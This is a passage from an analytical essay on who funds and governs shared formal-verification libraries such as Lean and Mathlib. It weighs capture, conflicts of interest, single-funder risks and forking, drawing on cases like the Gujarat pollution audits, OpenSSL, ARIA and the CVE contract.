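Shifts in decisions should be easier to show in a verification library, because its version history normally records who changed each definition and when. The users' common interest can also be stated in a testable form, for example that a certified robot should stop in time in the weather it works in. Strong evidence of capture would then combine a series of changes that favoured one party, good measurements that the steward ignored, and a message or grant condition that linked the two.

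Review times could provide weaker evidence. Suppose reviewers take five days to review the funder's proposals and 30 days to review everyone else's. The funder's proposals may be shorter or better prepared, so an investigator would need to compare proposals of similar length on similar subjects, before and after the funding began. If the gap appeared only afterwards, the funding would be a likely cause. The investigator would still have to show that other users were worse off.

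Few cases will meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition exceptionally demanding and notes that they name just one American agency, the former airline regulator, as coming close. That standard makes sense for publicly accusing a funder. But a steward that waited for that much proof before rechecking a suspicious definition in the library would usually act too late, and little is lost if a second review finds nothing wrong.

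The known facts about Lean fall well short of such proof. Amazon has influence over Lean and perhaps a motive to misuse it, but there is no known demand from a funder and no known decision that left other users worse off.

They do not rule out capture either. The terms of Amazon's gift are still private, and hiring decisions, omissions and early warnings would leave little trace in the code. Review order is easier to study because Mathlib's proposals and reviews are public. Anyone could test whether the eight maintainers who work for organisations that Gerko has funded prioritise their colleagues' work.

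## Conflicts of interest when certified companies pay

Even if such a test found no favouritism, the eight maintainers would have a conflict of interest whenever they reviewed a colleague's work. A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when a private interest could interfere with a duty to others, even if it never does and the person has done nothing wrong. Here the private interest is the maintainer's job, and the duty is to the library's users.

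A maintainer can have a conflict of interest without the library being captured. Suppose a maintainer who works for a maker of fast robots has to decide whether to lower the standard braking rate from 8 m/s² to 4, and approves the change after studying the road tests, even though it costs the employer money. Capture can also happen without a personal conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the NIST staff who kept Dual EC in the standard stood to gain from it. They deferred to the NSA because they lacked the expertise to overrule it.

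A conflict of interest is much easier to prove than capture. An outsider can usually find out who employs a maintainer, but proving capture requires evidence about a series of decisions and what caused them.

### A developer that certifies its own system

The conflict is greatest when one company funds a library, employs some of its maintainers and uses it to certify its own products. Amazon is already in a similar but milder position, since it funds Lean and uses it to verify its own software.

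Suppose an AI developer supplies 60 per cent of a library's budget and employs three of its 12 maintainers. The developer wants to certify an AI system that controls part of a power grid, and the regulator allows at most 20 outages a year. In the library's model of the grid, the system causes 40 losses of supply a year, 25 of which last less than three minutes. The system fails if the library counts every loss of supply as an outage, but passes with 15 outages if it counts only those that last three minutes or more. Engineers could defend either definition, because a short interruption hardly matters to most households but can stop a factory.

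The argument that this arrangement is dangerous has four premises.

1. A company that pays for a library gains when certificates become easier to obtain.
2. The people it pays have discretion over how easy certificates are to obtain.
3. Outsiders find it hard to observe how those people use their discretion.
4. People whose discretion is hard to observe tend to favour whoever pays them.
5. So the library's definitions will tend to shift in the payer's favour.

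The first three premises depend on how the library works. The fourth is a claim about people, and the best evidence for it comes from pollution audits and drug research.

### Whether the premises hold for a formal library

One possible reply to the first premise is that bad definitions hurt the developer too. If its system cuts power to a hospital, a certificate won't prevent lawsuits. Customers might also stop trusting the library's other certificates, including those for the developer's other products.

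This reply is partly right. Suppose the three-minute rule lets the developer start selling a year earlier, which is worth $5 million to it, but raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. An accident would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $400 million. The developer's expected loss is $2 million, so its expected net gain is $3 million. Everyone else's expected loss is $8 million. The developer would oppose a definition so lenient that its expected losses exceeded $5 million, but it would still prefer one that is too lenient for the public.

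A lenient definition also applies to rivals' systems, so the developer gains an advantage only if the definition suits its own product better than theirs. The three-minute rule would do so if the developer's system failed often but briefly, while a rival's failed rarely but for hours.

The second premise holds for definitions but not for proofs, which the kernel checks. Maintainers decide what counts as an outage, which events the grid model includes, and which measurements are good enough to set its parameters.

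The third premise is plausible even though anyone can read a public library's code and its history of changes, because reading a decision is not enough to judge the motive behind it. The three-minute rule would look like a sensible clarification in the history, and an outsider could not tell whether the same maintainer would have written it while working for a different company. Few people check the definitions carefully anyway, as Buzzard's experience with the finite simple groups suggests.

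### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence for the fourth premise comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit pollution audits but chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants and kept it for the others.

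Under the old system, most of the plants that auditors reported as within the government's limit on particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, were actually breaking it. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system. Those plants no longer picked their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at some of the plants (a back-check). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

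Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully only under the new rules, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from who the auditors were. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

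This is strong evidence that who pays an examiner can affect what the examiner reports. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. A steward that copied only the central fund would have no reason to expect an 80 per cent improvement.

The trial applies best to the measured numbers in a world model. If a robot maker hires a laboratory to measure its robots' brakes, and the laboratory hopes to be hired again, it has the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat auditor. A steward could choose the laboratory at random, pay it from a common fund and have another laboratory repeat some of the tests.

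A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney and show that the first auditor lied, but no measurement can show that a definition of "outage" is wrong. Reviewers of a definition would therefore have less fear of exposure than the Gujarat auditors did. However, a definition stays public for years, whereas an auditor's readings described one plant on one day, so an honest critic has much longer to find a problem with the definition.

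### Sponsored drug studies

Drug research provides more relevant evidence on definitions, because a company can influence a study through its design without falsifying data. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined this in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug or medical device makers with studies that had other funding.

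Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to conclude in its favour. If 60 of every 100 independent studies reported that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their results.

The sponsored trials were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The authors concluded that these usual checks of method miss some of the bias. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or choose to measure the outcome on which its drug does best.

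Sponsorship was not random here, so another possible explanation is that companies simply pay to test drugs that are more likely to work. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) gives a reason to doubt that this explains everything. It looked at studies that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90 per cent of the 33 studies with company funding, the reported result favoured the sponsor's drug. The results contradicted one another, because each drug tended to win when its own maker paid.

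A drug trial with a badly chosen comparison resembles a valid proof about a badly chosen definition. The standard checks confirm that both follow the rules, but they do not test whether somebody picked the question to suit the answer. A developer that proposes the three-minute rule because its own system passes is doing roughly what a trial sponsor does when it picks the most favourable outcome.

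The size of the effect in trials does not carry over to shared libraries. A company designs a trial around its own product, whereas a definition in a shared library has to serve other users, some of whom are rivals with a reason to object. That should make the bias smaller in a library, although nobody has measured it. A steward could do so by asking judges to rate how lenient company and academic definitions of the same subjects are, without telling them who proposed each one.

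### Mathematicians paid to check AI results

OpenAI and Anthropic now help pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, including the two companies' own. The need for such evaluation became obvious on 7 October 2026, when OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers it had released the day before because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it.

On 15 October the Simons Foundation, an early funder of Lean, announced a $15 million programme with both companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the money will support workshops, conferences and other activities in which researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. The companies are therefore helping to fund both the reviewers and the development of review standards.

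OpenAI is contributing $5 million and will also provide models and computing power. Reports differ on Anthropic's share. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts it at $5 million, including computing power and access to its Claude models. EconoTimes says the announcements gave no separate amounts for Anthropic or the foundation.

The Simons Foundation will oversee the awards and invite proposals for them, so the companies do not choose the recipients. Its president, David Spergel, said that the mathematical community must lead the discussions. The arrangement closely follows advice published two weeks earlier by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine prominent mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI companies should pay for people to understand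 the results those companies release. It recommended that existing nonprofits with established procedures decide which projects to fund, and that neither the companies nor AGMAI do so.

In September, before the programme funded this work, mathematicians at Caltech wrote that checking and correcting AI companies' results brought them no pay, credit or recognition, according to 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, another Chinese news report. The programme can help with pay but does not by itself provide credit.

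The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians critical of the AI companies, went further. On 7 October, AHM (2026) called OpenAI's release of more than 700 files a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The statement came eight days before the Simons announcement, so it wasn't about the programme, but a mathematician who followed its advice would presumably avoid the programme too. Some journalists treated the donation as a response to such criticism. Euronews did so in the headline *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026), as did Stenlund (2026) in *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker*, an article on a Swedish business site. The terms of the donation matter more than the motive, because a company can give money to improve its reputation and still pay for honest work.

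Under its terms, the programme removes the most direct conflict, because a mathematician who finds a serious error in an OpenAI proof does not have to ask OpenAI for the next grant. OpenAI and Anthropic are also rivals, so neither has much reason to cover up the other's mistakes. But both benefit if people believe AI-produced mathematics is valuable, and pooling their money does not offset this shared interest.

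Model access is harder than money to separate from the company that provides it. The foundation can mix OpenAI's dollars with its own, but only OpenAI can supply its models. A researcher whose project depends on one of them might hesitate to criticise the company. Written terms could reduce this risk, for example by guaranteeing access for the whole grant whatever the researcher publishes.

The programme also differs from the Gujarat system in how it matches examiners with work. Mathematicians propose what they want to study, so AI enthusiasts may apply more often than sceptics. Random assignment would prevent that, but few mathematicians could evaluate a result outside their own field, and a workshop needs people who want to attend. The arrangement suits research better than certification, where somebody has to examine the awkward cases as well as the interesting ones.

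AGMAI chose a different protection by taking no money. It says that OpenAI had approached some of its members about an external advisory board, and that they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements, and that the Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical support. He admits that AI companies can ignore the group and will probably try to present its advice to suit themselves.

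AHM accused OpenAI of drawing legitimacy from the group while ignoring the first request in the group's advice, which was to stop testing advanced problems on private models. Unpaid advisers can avoid a financial conflict of interest and still lend their reputation to a company whose decisions they don't control. Volunteers are also a poor source of routine labour. Nine eminent mathematicians can write recommendations in their spare time, but a library needs people to review dozens of changes every week.

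### Four remedies compared

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Maintainers state who employs them, and funders publish the size and terms of their gifts. Outsiders need this information before they can apply any other remedy, and it might lead a reader to examine the three-minute rule more closely. But disclosure doesn't reduce the payer's influence, and it may even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, helped by advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

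That experiment used strangers and a jar of coins. Disclosure should work better for maintainers, because they have reputations among colleagues who can examine their arguments. The result still gives a steward good reason not to treat a published list of employers as a sufficient safeguard.

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. In the grid example, the developer's three employees would not vote on the definition of an outage, but the other maintainers would still fear losing 60 per cent of the budget. Recusal can also exclude the people who know most about the subject, so a sensible version lets them give evidence in public before the others decide. Foundations' charters often contain recusal rules, which vary in how strictly they define a conflict.

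With a pooled fund, several companies pay into one fund and the steward pays reviewers from it, so no reviewer depends on a particular company. But if the money comes from fees on certificates, the steward has an incentive to avoid stricter standards. Suppose it charges $2,000 for each certificate it registers and registers 1,000 a year. If a stricter definition of outage would make a quarter of the systems fail, adopting it would cost the steward $500,000 a year. Charging for every application, whether or not it succeeds, would weaken that incentive, and a levy on company sales would weaken it further.

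Pooling funds does not help when all the contributors want the same lenient definition, as rival manufacturers may. Contributions from electricity customers, insurers or the government would make the pool more balanced, because they lose money in a power outage.

Random assignment prevents a company from choosing who reviews its proposals. How well it works depends on how many qualified reviewers the library has. Suppose three reviewers decide on the three-minute rule. The table gives the chance that the developer's employees could approve it without any outsider's vote.

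| Rule for choosing and voting | 3 of 12 qualified reviewers work for the developer | 3 of 4 qualified reviewers work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks the panel, and a majority decides | 100% | 100% |
| Random panel, and a majority decides | 13% | 100% |
| Random panel, and all three must agree | 0.5% | 25% |
| The developer's employees recuse themselves | 0% | 0%, but only one reviewer is left |

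Random assignment is a substantial protection when there are 12 reviewers, even without recusal. If there are only four, a random panel always has a majority from the developer, and recusal leaves too few people to form a panel. Specialised parts of a formal library may well have that few reviewers, because reviewers need to know both the proof assistant and the subject. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends that subject experts guide how formal libraries are built and maintained. This is sound advice about quality, but it would also increase the number of conflicts in a field where most of the experts work for AI developers.

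A steward with too few reviewers could pay to train more, or borrow a method from the Gujarat back-checks. It could ask a second group to write its own version of a definition from the plain-language purpose, without seeing the first version, and publish any differences. If the second group counted short interruptions as outages and the developer's employees had not, the maintainers would have to explain their choice. The steward would need to do this only for a random sample of the definitions that affect who gets a certificate. If somebody had slanted five definitions and the steward sampled one in five, it would have a 67 per cent chance of examining at least one of the slanted ones.

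AI reviewers, which the Tau Ceti library already uses, could greatly reduce the shortage. But the conflict of interest would remain if the developer supplied the model that reviewed its proposals. A random draw would then have to choose among models from different companies, because three copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots.

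## The case for a single funder, and the risk that it leaves

Most remedies for conflicts of interest cost money, and a neutral steward that can't afford them may serve its users worse than a steward with a single rich funder.

### What one funder can do that many can't

A shared library also helps companies that don't pay for it, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay. Suppose a library costs $10 million a year and is worth $500,000 a year to each of 40 robot makers. Together they would gain $20 million from it, but none would pay for it alone, and each would be better off if the other 39 paid. A larger company that would gain $12 million a year could pay the whole cost and still come out ahead. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group is much more likely to get a shared good if one member wants it enough to buy it for everybody.

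One funder can also make the parts fit together. If five funders each pay a team to model a vehicle, the teams may produce five models that define speed or braking differently. Somebody would have to connect up to ten pairs of models. A single funder can choose one model at the start and require every team to use it.

A long project with one funder faces fewer interruptions than one with several, but a much greater risk of collapse. Suppose every funder has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. With five equal funders, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one leaves and the steward has to look for money. With one funder, that chance is only 10 per cent, but the project loses all its funding if that funder leaves. The chance that three or more of the five leave in the same year is below 1 per cent.

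A single funder is also easier to hold to account. When hundreds of companies use a library that none of them has promised to maintain, each can say the work was somebody else's job.

### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

That happened with OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a bug in it called Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to confirm that the connection still worked. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check it. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was about 64,000 bytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The bug had been in released versions for two years. One developer had contributed the code, and the colleague who reviewed it missed the mistake.

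No company controlled OpenSSL, and hardly any had given it money. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised funds for the project, wrote that month that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Most of its income came from contract work, and its total income had never reached $1 million in a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

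Within weeks, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Any of these companies could easily have afforded to hire those two people years earlier.

OpenSSL had little funding, but its customers still influenced what went into it. Its developers had added Dual EC, the random number generator in which the NSA probably hid a back door, because a sponsor asked for it. In December 2013 Marquess disclosed that a bug had prevented OpenSSL's version from ever working and that nobody had noticed. The request did no harm, but a project that depends on small contracts has little freedom to refuse what a sponsor asks for.

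OpenSSL's history is stronger evidence that a shared library needs funding than that it should have a single funder. A group of rival companies eventually paid for the work, and six full-time developers might also have missed the Heartbleed bug. But the group formed only after the bug was discovered, whereas one willing company could have paid earlier.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has been that kind of early funder for verification tools. It has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, and in February 2025 it offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams to build the programme's shared software platform. The call for proposals required the teams building the core software to implement a mathematical language that other ARIA teams were designing. After 12 months, ARIA would decide whether they could continue, based on how well they had worked out what that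 language required.

Users can take the software under either the MIT licence or the Apache 2 licence, both of which let anyone copy, change and sell it. Teams also had to promise not to use patents from the work aggressively against others. ARIA said it chose these terms because the platform might one day let many parties check claims about each other's AI systems, and those parties would trust it only if it was open.

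ARIA has changed its plans quickly. In June 2025 it offered £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation for machine-learning research, and it welcomed applicants who wanted to set up a new nonprofit to do the work. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved so fast that Dalrymple expected them to have many of the needed abilities soon anyway, and thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. When Dalrymple mentioned this, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call.

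The £18 million went to the shared tools instead, according to Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity, for which it offered £20 million in May 2026. A foundation with ten paying members would probably have moved more slowly, especially if some of them had hoped to win the £18 million.

That speed hurt anyone who had spent months on an application or had started to set up a nonprofit. ARIA limited the damage by letting its existing projects on physical systems run to their planned end and leaving the tool builders' contracts unchanged. But a future director could move money away from the tools just as quickly.

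The cybersecurity funding gives ARIA more control than the earlier grants did. Under Ammann's call for proposals, teams own the software they build but must publish its specifications and proofs. If a team does nothing to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence. The agency also approves each team's target in every eight-week cycle, and it won't negotiate its funding terms.

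Some of this control protects users. ARIA wants to pay a separate "red team" to attack every system that the other teams build, and it will not let one organisation do both jobs. It also invites teams to verify proof checkers themselves, because it expects AI systems to find any faults they contain. The soundness bugs found in Lean that summer supported that prediction. A group of software makers might have been less willing to fund attacks on their own products.

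ARIA is a public body created by Parliament and accountable to it. But Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't demand its internal papers. They know how the £18 million decision was made mainly because ARIA chose to publish the interview.

In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still gave the budget as £59 million and listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active. If the tools succeed, the funder's planned departure at the end of 2027 will come just as users start to depend on them.

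### Corporate dominance in OpenStack

A company that supports a project can also leave. In *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems*, Zhang, Stol and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to projects that rely on one company. They examined OpenStack, a large family of open-source projects for running cloud services that is hosted by a foundation and has many corporate contributors.

The study counted a company as dominating a project if it made more than half of the commits (recorded changes to the code) to one version. Dominance was common even though OpenStack as a whole had many corporate contributors, and projects that one company dominated were less likely to survive.

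That finding counts against the single funder, but it doesn't prove that dominance causes projects to fail. In one of the patterns that Zhang and colleagues identified, the dominant company was the only one left after the others had gone. The project may have been failing before then, and the remaining company may even have kept it going longer. A company may also dominate a small or specialised project because nobody else needs it.

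The measure doesn't capture money given without code. A donor could pay for a library's entire staff without making any commits, and a company that made 60 per cent of the commits might supply little of the budget. A steward would have to count both commits and money to know how exposed it was to a funder leaving. Engineers can also be harder to replace than money, as de Moura would be for Lean.

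### The CVE contract

Governments can leave projects too, sometimes without meaning to. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each known security flaw its own number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. The numbers let a software company and a hospital confirm that they mean the same flaw, much as shared definitions let a regulator compare two certificates. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list under a contract from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, notes that the list relies heavily on American money and oversight although the whole world uses it.

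On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding to run the CVE database of cyber vulnerabilities would lapse the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reported that the existing list would stay online, but MITRE would add nothing to it after 16 April. MITRE warned that a break could harm national databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late on the night of 15 April.

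The extension lasted 11 months. Government Technology reported that a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, announced its launch the next day, aiming to make the programme stable and independent. Its founders had prepared in case the government stopped paying.

CISA's Matt Hartman later denied that money had been short and blamed a problem with administering the contract, which the agency had solved before the contract could lapse. CISA was facing deep cuts at the time, so outsiders had reason to worry about money too. But if Hartman was right, a funder that wanted the programme to continue came within hours of stopping it by accident. A steward can therefore lose its only funder without having displeased it.

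The arrangement became more secure in 2026. In March, Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to Brumfield's sources, the programme seemed to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. A copy of the article on longform.social adds that the CVE board learned on 21 January that there would be "no funding cliff in March".

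Some members of Congress wanted a stronger guarantee, and there was a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). The security company runZero reported that on 29 June a House committee allowed the amendment to go forward for consideration. CISA officials saw some value in such a law but warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). ARIA's change of course in 2025 shows why a funder might want to keep the freedom to adapt. A law would also not guarantee funding, since Congress decides on spending separately.

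Secure funding does not guarantee a good list. In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE entries as their number surged. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress. CISA pays for the programme, plans its improvement and holds the figures, so users have few ways to press it to do better.

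### The grant that the Python Software Foundation refused

Sometimes the money is available but its conditions are unacceptable. The Python Software Foundation (PSF) is a nonprofit that supports the Python programming language and runs PyPI, the website from which most Python users download packages. In January 2025 it applied to the US National Science Foundation for $1.5 million over two years. The grant would fund tools to check every new package for signs of malicious code, instead of waiting for somebody to report a problem.

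The application succeeded, but in October 2025 the PSF turned the money down. The terms required it to affirm that it did not and would not run programmes that "advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The condition applied to everything the PSF did, including work the grant didn't pay for. If the government decided that the PSF had broken the terms, it could take back money the PSF had already spent. Supporting a diverse community of programmers is part of the PSF's mission, and its board voted unanimously to withdraw.

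The grant would have added 15 per cent to the PSF's annual budget of about $5 million. Repaying all of it would have taken 30 per cent of a year's budget. The PSF was able to refuse because it had not yet hired anyone with the money. A library that already received 70 per cent of its income from one government would have had to accept the terms or dismiss most of its staff.

ARIA's conditions are easier to accept because they mostly concern the work it pays for. A steward can publish its proofs, or do most of a project in Britain as ARIA normally requires, without changing the rest of its activities. A condition on the whole organisation, however, gives the funder power over work that other people support. The threat of repayment adds to that power because the steward might have to return money it has already spent.

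In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to give the PSF $1.5 million over two years, partly for the same kind of security work, so the PSF had replaced the whole sum within three months. Few libraries are as widely used as Python, though, and a specialised collection of vehicle models could not expect replacement funding on that scale. Anthropic also depends heavily on Python, so the PSF had exchanged a donor with political conditions for one with commercial interests.

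### How long a reserve lasts

A steward can prepare for a funder's departure by saving. Suppose a library spends $10 million a year, $7 million of which comes from one funder, and has $4 million in reserve. If the funder leaves, the reserve will cover the $7 million annual shortfall for about seven months. To cover it for two years, the library would need a reserve of $14 million.

The steward can stretch the reserve by spending less or finding other donors. Let R be the reserve, G the money the funder used to give each year, N the new money raised each year, and C the annual cut in spending. The reserve then lasts for

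R / (G − N − C) years

| Response when the funder leaves | Annual shortfall | How long $4 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | 7 months |
| Cut spending by $2 million | $5 million | 10 months |
| Raise $3.5 million from others | $3.5 million | 14 months |
| Do both | $1.5 million | 32 months |

The two responses together help far more than either alone, but the table leaves out any delay before they take effect, and raising money takes time. CISA's emergency extension began in April 2025, and the CVE board learned roughly nine months later that the funding was safe. A library with seven months of reserves would have run out of money before then.

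A notice period can be as valuable as savings. If the funder had to announce its departure a year in advance and keep paying until it left, the library would have 19 months of funding left instead of seven. Gaining the same 12 months through savings would take $7 million. Saving that much at $1 million a year would take seven years, and donors may resent a steward that saves their gifts instead of spending them.

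A reserve also makes it easier for the steward to disagree with a funder who stays. The steward would have time to find other donors if the funder left, so it can settle a disputed definition with less concern about losing that funder.

### One funder or too little money

Neglect is a greater danger than bias for the kernel and the ordinary mathematics beneath a certificate, so a single funder is usually better there than a neutral steward that can't pay for maintenance. Lean, with its few large donors, is probably safer than it would be with none.

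The answer is different for safety definitions and model parameters, because no checker can detect whether they are slanted. If an underfunded but neutral steward has not yet defined "collision", the regulator at least knows it lacks a usable certificate. If the robot maker has paid for a lenient definition and its own employees have approved it, the regulator may trust a certificate it shouldn't. In that case a city would do better to wait, or to write the few lines it needs itself.

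The funder's own interests also matter. ARIA has no robots to certify, so its money creates less of a conflict of interest than the same amount from a robot maker. A government or charity that pays for the definitions and lets the maintainers decide what they say may well be a better funder than a group of manufacturers, even though the group has more members.

The harm from losing the funder grows as the library becomes more widely used. In its first year, when hardly any certificates depend on it, the funder's departure would mostly waste the funder's own money, and speed matters more than a large reserve. After ten years, thousands of products might need the library to be kept up to date, and a seven-month reserve that may have been sensible at the start would be reckless.

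## Forking as a check on the steward

Users who object to how a steward runs a shared library can copy its files and develop the copy separately, under different control. Programmers call such a copy a fork. The code-hosting site GitHub also uses the word for the temporary copies people make to propose a change, so researchers often call a lasting split a "hard fork." A downstream library isn't a fork, because it imports the original and adds to it.

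Lean and Mathlib use the Apache License 2.0, which gives anyone permanent permission to copy, change and redistribute the code for free. Contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. Anyone who distributes a changed version must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed, but they don't have to publish the changes themselves. The steward can release later versions on stricter terms, but it can't revoke the licence for versions it has already published.

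### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints are more effective when the people making them could leave. A steward that expects users to fork the library because of a slanted definition has a reason to correct the definition first, so the threat of a fork can work even if nobody carries it out. But a library may also have no forks because its users would find it too difficult to leave.

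Hirschman's interest in the subject began with Nigeria's railways, whose service remained poor despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways no longer heard their complaints. The lost fares did little to change the railways' behaviour because the state covered their losses.

A library with a single funder charges its users nothing, so it loses no income when they leave, unless the funder cares how many remain. If everyone who objected to a lenient definition left, the steward would hear only from users who liked it. Amazon says it values Lean's large community, so the threat of a fork should matter somewhat to Amazon. It would matter less to a funder that wanted the library mainly to certify its own products.

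### What a fork leaves behind

The licence covers the files, but a library also depends on things that nobody can copy.

- The name. The Apache licence gives no right to use the steward's trademarks, except to describe where the code came from.
- The reviewers. Mathlib's maintainers know why its definitions take the form they do, and a fork would have to persuade some of them to move or train replacements. According to research cited in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), the people who run a hard fork are usually not those who stay with the original, and the two groups have little contact.
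- The build servers. Somebody has to compile every change together with the rest of the library. In Buzzard's *sloplib* (2026), a discussion on Lean's forum, Anne Baanen mentions that Mathlib has ten machines for this.
- Recognition. A regulator that accepts certificates based on the official library need not accept those based on a fork. Palomar, a registry of verified results run by the Lean FRO, already has a rule of this kind. A result that uses the AI-written library Tau Ceti must rely on one of the versions that the project has officially tagged, according to Tau Ceti's documentation.

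### Why proofs are hard to move

Ordinary programs can often switch to a fork unchanged. A website that keeps data in a database sends it commands such as "save this value", and a forked database only has to respond the same way. A proof, however, depends on how the definitions it uses are built as well as how they behave.

Suppose an official library and its fork each describe a vehicle:

```
structure Official.Vehicle where
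  speed : ℚ
  braking : ℚ

structure Fork.Vehicle where
  speed : ℚ
  braking : ℚ
```

The two descriptions have the same contents, but Lean treats them as different types because they were declared separately. A theorem about every `Official.Vehicle` therefore doesn't apply to a `Fork.Vehicle`. To reuse it, somebody has to write a function that converts one into the other and prove that the conversion preserves everything the theorem mentions. That takes a few lines for two fields, but could take months for hundreds of connected types and operations. As Arthur Paulino put it in the *sloplib* discussion, two definitions of the natural numbers will never match in Lean, even if they work identically.

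Formulas are easier to move than types. Lean can expand two copies of the stopping-distance formula and confirm that they are the same, so a theorem about one also holds for the other.

A new fork starts with the same names as the original, and Lean cannot load two files together if they define the same name. Nobody can combine a proof from the fork with one from the original until someone renames one set of definitions. Even two versions of the same library can cause similar problems. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* explains that projects now update Mathlib at different times, which prevents other libraries from building on several of them at once.

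The original also keeps changing. Rothgang and his co-authors write that renamings, generalisations and reorganisations are extremely common in Mathlib. When Mathlib's developers rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one. If a fork brought in changes less often than that, proofs using the old names could break without the warning ever appearing. A fork that brought in no changes would soon lack a lot of material, since Mathlib grew from 1.9 million lines in mid-2025 to about 2.5 million in 2026.

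Users can avoid much of this work by copying less of the library. If they dispute only the braking rate and the definition of a collision, they can put their own versions in a small downstream library, import everything else, and redo only the proofs that depend on those two definitions. This suits most safety definitions, because few other parts of a library build on them. It would not help if users disputed the definition of a vehicle and every other definition in the traffic model depended on it.

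### A five-year comparison

Suppose a steward adopts definitions that favour its funder, and these cost the other users $3 million a year in lost sales and extra testing, or $15 million over five years. A fork would end that loss. Setting it up would cost $2 million, and maintaining it would cost $1.2 million a year. Because some regulators and customers would accept only the official library, the users would also lose $1.5 million a year in business. The five-year cost of the fork is

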